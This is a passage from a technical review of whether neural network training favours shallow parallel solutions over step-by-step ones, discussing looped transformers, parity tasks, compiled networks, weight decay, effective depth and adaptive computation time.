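If separate networks need 100 examples for each of nine lengths and one network needs 900 to learn them all, κ is 1 and learning one length has not helped with the others. If the one network needs only 100, κ is 9. With a label at each number, κ was 1.1 for the transformer, 4.1 for the LSTM and 9.8 for the state-space model. When the transformer wrote out the running remainders, κ fell to 0.28, so one network trained on all the lengths needed more data than the separate networks combined. Results were similar on rearrangements of five objects, where order matters. High κ also correlated with success on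 sequences twice as long as those in training.

This supports the idea that a single reusable update is hard for transformers to learn. But an LSTM differs from a transformer in much more than weight sharing. For example, it cannot go back to earlier inputs and count them all at once. A looped transformer would have been a closer comparison, but the study did not include one.

### What loops learn

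*Inside the Loop* (2026) makes that closer comparison on a task where each item points to another and the network must follow the pointers for a given number of hops. With identical training and the same number of passes through a layer, looped transformers solved the task, while ordinary ones with eight times as many parameters did not. The ordinary transformers succeeded only with a lower learning rate or labels for their intermediate layers.

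The success with a lower learning rate is especially informative because lowering the rate changes only the path that training takes. The network, the data and the volume of every solution stay the same. Suitable weights must therefore have existed already, but training at the higher rate did not reach them.

In most runs, the looped networks took about one hop per pass when they had enough passes, and several hops per pass when they didn't. The researchers checked this by reading the intermediate states and by changing them to see whether the answer changed. The networks that took one hop per pass could presumably have taken several, as others did with fewer passes, so a general preference for low serial depth doesn't explain why they used the extra passes.

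Sharing weights across layers separates learnability from running time more cleanly than it separates learnability from volume, because sharing also shortens the description of a step-by-step solution. Suppose one in a thousand random settings of a layer carries out the required step. In an ordinary network that needs six such layers, all six do so once in 10¹⁸ draws. A looped network reuses one layer, so it succeeds once in a thousand draws. A large table that fits in a single layer gains nothing comparable from sharing. A bias towards short descriptions or large volumes would therefore also make step-by-step solutions more common in looped networks.

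Repeating the same block doesn't guarantee that a network applies the same rule on every pass, either. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained networks to walk eight steps through a graph by repeating a two-layer block six or eight times, with labels only for the final answer. Readouts after each pass showed that the algorithm could differ between passes of the same network.

### Trained networks beside compiled ones

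Weight sharing made no visible difference on parity. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) built a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so a solution is known to exist before any training. One of their programs keeps a running parity. In each layer, one more position combines its left neighbour's parity with its own bit. Another program counts the ones in a single layer.

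They then trained looped and ordinary transformers on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. For comparison, they trained the MLPs of compiled networks to imitate each program's intermediate values. The table shows accuracy for networks with access to the relative positions of symbols.

| Network | Up to 20 bits | 21 to 40 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the running bit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
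| Imitates counting | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| 40 layers, separate weights | 100% | 55% | 51% |
| 40 layers, shared weights | 100% | 54% | 48% |
| 8 layers, shared weights | 100% | 65% | 52% |

The 40-layer networks had enough layers for the running bit, but they behaved as if they were counting the ones. They got some longer strings right, but only strings with no more ones than they had seen in training. When a string had more ones than that, they gave almost the same answer every time. A network using a running bit wouldn't depend on the count like this. Networks with absolute position numbers also failed on longer strings, but that is weak evidence about their method, because a running bit tied to position numbers would fail on those strings too.

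The compiled running bit needs only 7 rules, while counting up to 20 ones needs 31, so a bias towards few rules would have favoured the running bit. Shaw and colleagues suggest that training favours algorithms that need fewer layers, which is close to a speed preference. They saw something similar on SCAN, a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into a list of actions. Their compiled program solves SCAN with up to 512 layers, but trained networks did no better with more layers. For example, on commands with longer outputs than those in training, looped networks scored 11% with two encoder layers and 5% with 256.

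These experiments don't show that the number of layers is what matters. Counting needs fewer layers, but it can also improve gradually during training, and all 40 layers run either way. In the triangle experiment, where counting is impossible, looped networks usually learned to work step by step, although shallower solutions existed. A general preference for few layers should have applied to both problems, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

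Training may find a heuristic even when an exact solution fits easily within the network. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand so that it drew one round of logical conclusions per layer, and it solved every problem of up to ten steps. They then trained BERT on problems of up to six steps. It was almost perfect on new problems from the same generator, but a network trained on one generator's problems got only 57% of another generator's six-step problems right. The trained networks relied partly on cues like the number of rules in a problem, because a conclusion is more likely to follow when there are more rules. Since these cues were nearly sufficient on the training data, the result provides little evidence about which of two exact solutions training would find.

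Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, propose that gradient descent learns shallow parallel algorithms best. They trained graph neural networks, which repeatedly update every node of a graph from its neighbours. On graphs larger than those in training, the networks averaged 95% on breadth-first search, which explores all neighbours at once, and 12% on depth-first search, which follows one path at a time. When the labels for breadth-first search traced one neighbour at a time, its score fell only to 93%, so longer traces don't explain the gap. But the two searches have different outputs, so training wasn't choosing between two solutions to one problem. The networks also scored about 99% on depth-first search at the sizes they had trained on, so they did learn it, but not a version that worked on larger graphs.

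### Starting from a known solution

If training prefers parallel solutions, a network that starts with a step-by-step one might abandon it. In the triangle experiment, networks that had already learned the step-by-step solution kept it when trained under the loss on every symbol, but networks trained under that loss from the start never learned it. The experimenter suspects that they would have learned it with enough data.

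If a network that starts at the step-by-step solution stays there during training, that solution is at or near a local minimum, but training could still favour faster solutions. Suppose the preference were slight, equivalent to lowering the parallel solution's loss by 0.001. The network would still stay where it started if every small change to its weights raised the loss, because gradient descent follows the local slope, however low the loss is at a distant minimum. The test can therefore detect only a preference strong enough to remove the minimum at the step-by-step solution.

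A network that moves away from its starting weights is just as hard to interpret. Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled two algorithms into graph networks: breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths. After further training, average accuracy was only 81% to 82%, and individual results varied widely with the order of the training data. Both algorithms are parallel, so the networks weren't giving up sequential computation. Saldyt and Kambhampati attribute the results to noise in training and to the artificial form of compiled weights, which pack important information into single numbers. The learned solutions lie in flatter minima, which fits that explanation.

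*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found more persistence in compiled transformers, where the ability to count a particular letter was still present inside the network after further training on a new task. Counting is also a parallel algorithm, so this result doesn't show whether training would keep a step-by-step one.

Shaw and colleagues have a theorem that does cover step-by-step programs. If the training data use every rule and every condition in a program, changing any single weight in the compiled MLP raises the loss. This is a weaker condition than a local minimum, because changing several weights together might still lower the loss. For example, starting from x = y = 0, the function x² + y² − 3xy rises if only x or only y changes, but falls if both increase equally. The theorem also assumes labels for the program's intermediate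 values and a penalty on large weights, so it doesn't show that the program would stay stable when trained only on final answers.

Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, used the starting weights to study a failure instead. At every input, the state-space models they examined multiply each coordinate of the state by one number and add another. They proved that one layer can track only systems in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Two layers can track the rearrangements of three objects, which combine like the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. The first layer records whether the number of reflections so far is odd or even, and the second adds up the rotations in the direction the first layer indicates.

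The researchers trained the two-layer models on sequences of up to 60 symbols, beginning with short ones, and tried several learning rates and sizes. None of these models stayed above 90% accuracy at a length of 100 or more, while an ordinary recurrent network succeeded at a length of 1,000. When training started close enough to the handmade two-layer solution, the model learned the task and handled sequences at least four times longer than those in training.

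A speed preference is a poor explanation for this failure. A computer can apply these updates one at a time or combine them in pairs, whatever the weights are, so the handmade solution takes no longer to run than the solutions that training found. Learnability and volume could each explain the failure, since training from a random start would miss the handmade solution if the path to it were hard to follow or the region around it were very small.

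## Whether anything in training rewards using fewer layers

A speed preference needs something in training that makes a solution with a low running cost (the computation a trained network spends on one input) better than one with a high running cost. The usual training loss doesn't obviously contain anything of the kind. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

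(1/m) Σ ℓ(h_W(x_i), y_i) + λ‖W‖².

Neither part of the loss measures time. The first part is the average error on m examples, where h_W(x) is the output of a network with weights W. The second part is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights.

A shallow solution also doesn't run any faster, because an ordinary network runs every layer on every input. It would run faster only if someone removed the unused layers after training, which is too late to affect gradient descent.

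The number of layers a solution uses could still affect training indirectly. A model that learns many tasks may have fewer layers available for each one, weight decay may penalize long circuits, and signals may degrade as they pass through many layers.

### Layers as a shared budget

The pressure to use fewer layers on one task because other tasks need them should be strongest in language models, which use the same layers to predict all kinds of text.

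Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, provide some evidence for it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on short family stories. In one story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to name Elizabeth's relation to Michael. When they let all the weights change, the models lost their general language ability and used many more of their layers to combine the relationships. When they instead used LoRA to make limited changes to the attention weights alone, the models kept their language ability and combined the relationships in about the same range of layers as before. Curth and colleagues conclude that keeping general language ability probably limits which layers are available for reasoning.

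However, LoRA also restricts how far the weights can move, and neither group's training data included general text alongside the stories. A cleaner test would train all the weights in both groups and add general text to only one group's data.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, trained networks from scratch on mathematics problems and varied only whether the loss included predicting the text of the question. On the four examples they examined, networks not trained to predict the question used more of their layers on the answer. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these networks had more spare capacity. But predicting the question may also have interfered with storing intermediate results, as the loss on every symbol may have done in the triangle experiment.

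The shared budget can't explain parallel solutions in networks that learn only one task. Shaw and colleagues' 40-layer networks learned only parity, yet behaved as if they were counting.

### Whether weight decay charges for layers

In a residual network, a layer whose weights are all zero leaves its input unchanged. Weight decay could therefore reward a network for leaving layers unused. Suppose every working layer needs weights whose squares add up to 10, and the weight decay coefficient λ is 0.0005. Twelve working layers then add 0.06 to the loss, and two add 0.01. The difference is small, but it could matter once the average error is close to zero.

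The penalty depends on the size of the weights, though, and extra layers sometimes allow smaller weights. For example, a network can magnify a signal a hundredfold with one weight of 100, whose square is 10,000. It can also use two weights of 10 in successive layers, whose squares add up to 200, or four weights of about 3.16, whose squares add up to 40. Hahn and Rofin showed that parity requires more magnification as strings get longer, so weight decay might even favour spreading the magnification over several layers.

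Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates a measure of the complexity of a residual network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the same function. One half of the theorem bounds the complexity a network needs, using a measure of circuit size that favours parallel circuits. If the circuit has n₁, n₂, … gates in successive layers, its size counts as

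(n₁^(2/3) + n₂^(2/3) + …)^(3/2).

Eight gates count as 8 side by side but 22.6 in a chain, so minimising this quantity would discourage long chains. But Jacot thinks the exponent is probably an artefact of the proof or of how the complexity measure is defined. That measure also differs from ordinary weight decay, because it counts weights more heavily when they have a larger effect on the output.

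In looped networks, time appears to be free. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers that store each weight with fixed precision. For complex enough functions, the smallest possible weight penalty, measured in units of the smallest non-zero weight, is about

K/log₂ K,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function. If K is a million, the penalty is about 50,000, however many steps the program takes to run. A loop can use the same weights a thousand times, and weight decay charges for them once. The theorem describes the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find.

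Weight decay could therefore be one source of a bias towards short descriptions, which would help looped networks learn the step-by-step solution in the triangle experiment. If so, the penalty on ordinary networks comes from storing the rule in every layer, not from running it repeatedly.

### Signals that weaken with depth

In most current transformers, every layer receives a normalised copy of the running total of earlier outputs and adds its own output to that total. Csordás and colleagues explain that all layers' outputs have about the same length at the start of training, so later layers have less influence. If 64 layers each add an output of length 1 in unrelated directions, the total has length 8, and the next layer can change it by only about an eighth. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay discourages this.

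*IMU-1* (2026) follows earlier work in calling this effect the "curse of depth", and counters it by dividing the normalised input of layer l by √l. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) describes a different problem, in which the gradient shrinks by a constant factor per layer as it travels back from the output. The number of layers over which it falls to 37% grows only logarithmically with the network's width, and it falls to 5% over three times that number. In a deep enough network, the earliest layers then receive too little signal to learn well.

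These effects could make long circuits hard to train, but that is a form of the learnability explanation. *LayerRoPE* (2026) helps separate that explanation from a preference for speed. A standard design stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. Dividing by √l did not solve the problem, since those networks got worse beyond 96 layers. The paper's own design, which widens the running total, kept improving almost steadily up to 512 layers. Extra layers add computation in all these designs, so a preference for less computation doesn't explain why only one of them could use the full depth. The problem also begins far beyond the eight or twelve layers used in most experiments with parity and similar problems.

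### Effective depth in image classifiers

Galanti and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that trained networks don't need more layers beyond a certain depth. At each layer of an image classifier, they averaged the network's internal values over all the training images in each class to get one centre per class. They then assigned every training image to the class with the nearest centre. The *effective depth* is the first layer at which this rule misclassifies at most a small share of the images, such as 1%.

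They trained convolutional networks, a common design for images, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In networks with eight or more hidden layers, the rule was almost perfect from the eighth layer on. They put the effective depth at 7, and adding layers barely changed it. They propose that, for a given dataset, all sufficiently deep networks of the same type reach about the same effective depth. They don't claim that this effective depth is the lowest depth that could separate the classes.

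Networks used more layers, as measured by effective depth, when the researchers made the task harder by replacing some labels with random ones, which the networks had to memorise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a ten-layer network had an effective depth of 5 with correct labels and 10 when 2% of the labels were random. On CIFAR-10, with a looser limit on errors, effective depth rose from 5 to 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random.

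In AI alignment, such results support an argument that SGD is already biased towards minimal depth. On this view, the most direct way to adjust how strongly a network favours speed is to find and change the mechanism behind this bias. One candidate mechanism is that multiplying many matrices in sequence tends to squash different directions together, so a long chain of layers can lose distinctions that a short one keeps.

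That mechanism would again make deep solutions hard to learn, without rewarding fast ones more. Weight decay is not an obvious cause in these networks either. They have no residual connections, so even a layer that adds nothing useful needs weights to pass its input on. They also rescale each layer's output, so halving all of a layer's weights barely changes the result, whether or not the layer is doing anything useful. The explanation may simply be that when early layers can already separate the classes, nothing in the loss favors postponing the separation to layer 15.

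Effective depth is also weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses. Suppose an eight-layer network computes the parity of eight bits by updating a running bit from layer to layer, finishing at layer 8. If we add eight idle layers on top, its effective depth is still 8. A constant effective depth is therefore as compatible with a step-by-step solution as with a parallel one.

A parallel solution can even have the greater effective depth. Suppose a network counts the ones in layer 1 and converts the count to a parity only in layer 12. The average count is 4 for both the even and the odd strings, so the two classes have the same centre. The nearest-centre rule therefore fails until layer 12, although the computation needs only two layers.

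### How language models use their depth

Csordás and colleagues studied the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 language models, mostly on mathematics. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on later layers, and almost none on the model's processing of later words. The second half still mattered for predicting the current word, and seems to refine a prediction that the first half has largely settled.

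The models showed no sign of using more depth on harder problems. About the same layers mattered for easy and hard mathematics problems, and for questions that required few or many look-ups. If the models solved these problems step by step within one pass, later steps should have moved into later layers.

Csordás and colleagues found that layers at the same relative position correspond best between a small and a large Qwen 2.5 model, so the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers. If models preferred shallow computation, as they may appear to, the larger one should finish in about as many layers as the small one and leave the rest idle.

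Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same pattern. One of their measures finds the layer where a model switches from mainly erasing its existing internal values to strengthening them. The table gives the results on school mathematics problems for models tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Total layers | Layers up to the change | Share |
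|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 33 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 47 | 73% |

As networks got deeper, the number of layers used stayed constant in Galanti and colleagues' image classifiers, while the share of layers used stayed roughly constant in Hu and colleagues' models. The two studies measure different things, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable. By one measure, a small model's effective depth was layer 1 on school mathematics and layers 20 and 24 on two other tests.

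Ordinary training can reward extra layers. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted the losses of about 200 language models and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly proportional to 1/depth, so doubling the number of layers would about halve it. They attribute this to many layers making similar small corrections, whose errors partly cancel. Much of the evidence for this mechanism comes from small residual networks without attention. If this explanation is right, a language model can have low serial depth, meaning no long chains of dependent steps, while still using all its layers.

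Curth and colleagues partly disagree with the claim that depth use is fixed. When tested on stories about family relationships, some of the larger models began to favour the right answer several layers earlier if the chain of relationships was short. Curth and colleagues suggest that previous studies missed this because those studies averaged over many words and defined difficulty loosely. The effect was clearer in the models whose weights they changed freely. Ordinary training on final answers can therefore produce networks that use more layers for longer problems, at least on a narrow task.

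### Networks that pay for each step

Some networks can vary how much they compute, which lets researchers charge for it. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network update its state several times on the same input. After each update, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and it stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Its answer is a weighted average of the answers after each update. The weights are the stopping numbers, except that the last one is whatever brings the total to 1. For a single input, the training loss is

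L + τ(N + R),

where L is the error, N the number of updates, R the weight of the last answer, and τ the charge. If the stopping numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, then N is 3 and R is 0.2. With τ = 0.01, the charge is 0.032.

Graves says that without any limit the network would take as many steps as it could, because delay postpones errors. That would be the opposite of a speed preference, although no experiment removed the time penalty entirely (the lowest was 0.0001).

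In one test, networks had to determine the parity of a 64-element input. Between 1 and 64 of the elements were randomly set to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0, and the label indicated whether the number of ones was odd. A network limited to one update was wrong almost 40% of the time. When the penalty on updates was 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. When the penalty was too high, networks stopped too early and failed. At intermediate penalties, the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero elements, and more steeply when the penalty was lower. Graves speculates that a higher penalty makes the network find the parity of larger chunks at each update and then combine them, but did not inspect the networks to check.

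At the lowest penalties per step, successful networks took very different numbers of steps. If training already favoured less computation, they should have settled on solutions with few steps even when the penalty was small. The spread suggests that training allowed solutions with many steps when extra steps added little penalty.

Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a control network that always makes the same number of updates, with no penalty for them. They counted the parity task as solved at 98% accuracy.

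| Network | Charge τ | Average updates | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.1 | 1.00 | Not solved |
| Adaptive | 0.01 | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Adaptive | 0.005 | 2.03 | 356,000 |
| Adaptive | 0.001 | 2.04 | 55,000 |
| Fixed | None | 2 | 22,000 |
| Fixed | None | 8 | 26,000 |

The network that made two updates was trained without a time penalty. It must still have found a largely parallel solution, because two updates are far too few to process up to 64 elements one at a time. Lowering the penalty tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, also hardly changed how many updates the adaptive networks made. On parity, then, a time penalty isn't needed to explain why training finds a parallel solution.

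The penalty had a larger effect when the task was to add numbers of up to five digits. Adaptive networks averaged 5.1 updates per number with a penalty of 0.01 and 6.7 with 0.005. A network with a fixed number of updates solved the task with only three per number, so even an explicit penalty didn't lead training to the solution with the fewest updates.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the direct charge with a target distribution for the stopping time. If p_n is the probability that the network stops at step n, and L_n is its error there, the loss is

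Σ p_n L_n + β KL(p ‖ p_G).

The second term measures how far the distribution of stopping times is from a geometric distribution p_G, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. A chance of 0.1 gives an average of ten steps, but networks trained with this target on 64-element parity ended up using about three.

The second term of the loss contains this apparent preference for speed. For a network that always stops at step n, the term equals 2.30 + 0.105(n − 1), apart from a small correction for the maximum number of steps, so each further step increases the penalty. Before multiplying by β, the penalty is 2.51 for stopping at step 3 and 3.25 for stopping at step 10. A network could avoid it by spreading its stopping times as the target does, but it would then often have to answer after only one or two steps.

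Banino and colleagues also trained networks on inputs with up to 48 non-zero elements and tested them on 49 to 96. The networks remained almost perfectly accurate and took about five steps instead of three. Graves's method did no better than chance on this test.

Halting also works in language models. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) describes a small controller that determines whether a model continues or answers after each adjustment to its internal state. Researchers could test the speed explanation on ordinary text by training the self-repeating transformer that The Decoder described, once with a penalty for each repetition and once without.

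Reasoning models, which write out long chains of text before they answer, already use a variable amount of computation, because each written symbol takes another pass through the network. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its complete answers, may or may not penalize this computation. A reward for correctness alone gives a model no direct incentive to be brief, but a length penalty does. For example, if a correct answer of n symbols earned 1 − 0.0001n, one of 1,000 symbols would earn 0.9 and one of 5,000 would earn 0.5. Such a penalty could lead a model to do more work in each pass and less in written steps, much as Graves suspects that a penalty on updates leads to larger chunks.

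Hu and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen 2.5 models with versions trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning. The imitating models reasoned better but used no more depth per token, so the improvement probably came from writing more. Their training increased the total computation by adding forward passes, not by making better use of the layers within each pass.

Penalizing computation also changes how networks treat easy and hard inputs. In experiments by Graves and by Banino and colleagues, penalized networks generally took few steps on easy inputs and more on hard ones. Language models trained in the ordinary way, without such a penalty, mostly lack this pattern. Hu and colleagues found about the same effective depth on everyday sentence completion as on competition mathematics, as one would expect if training doesn't reward stopping early.
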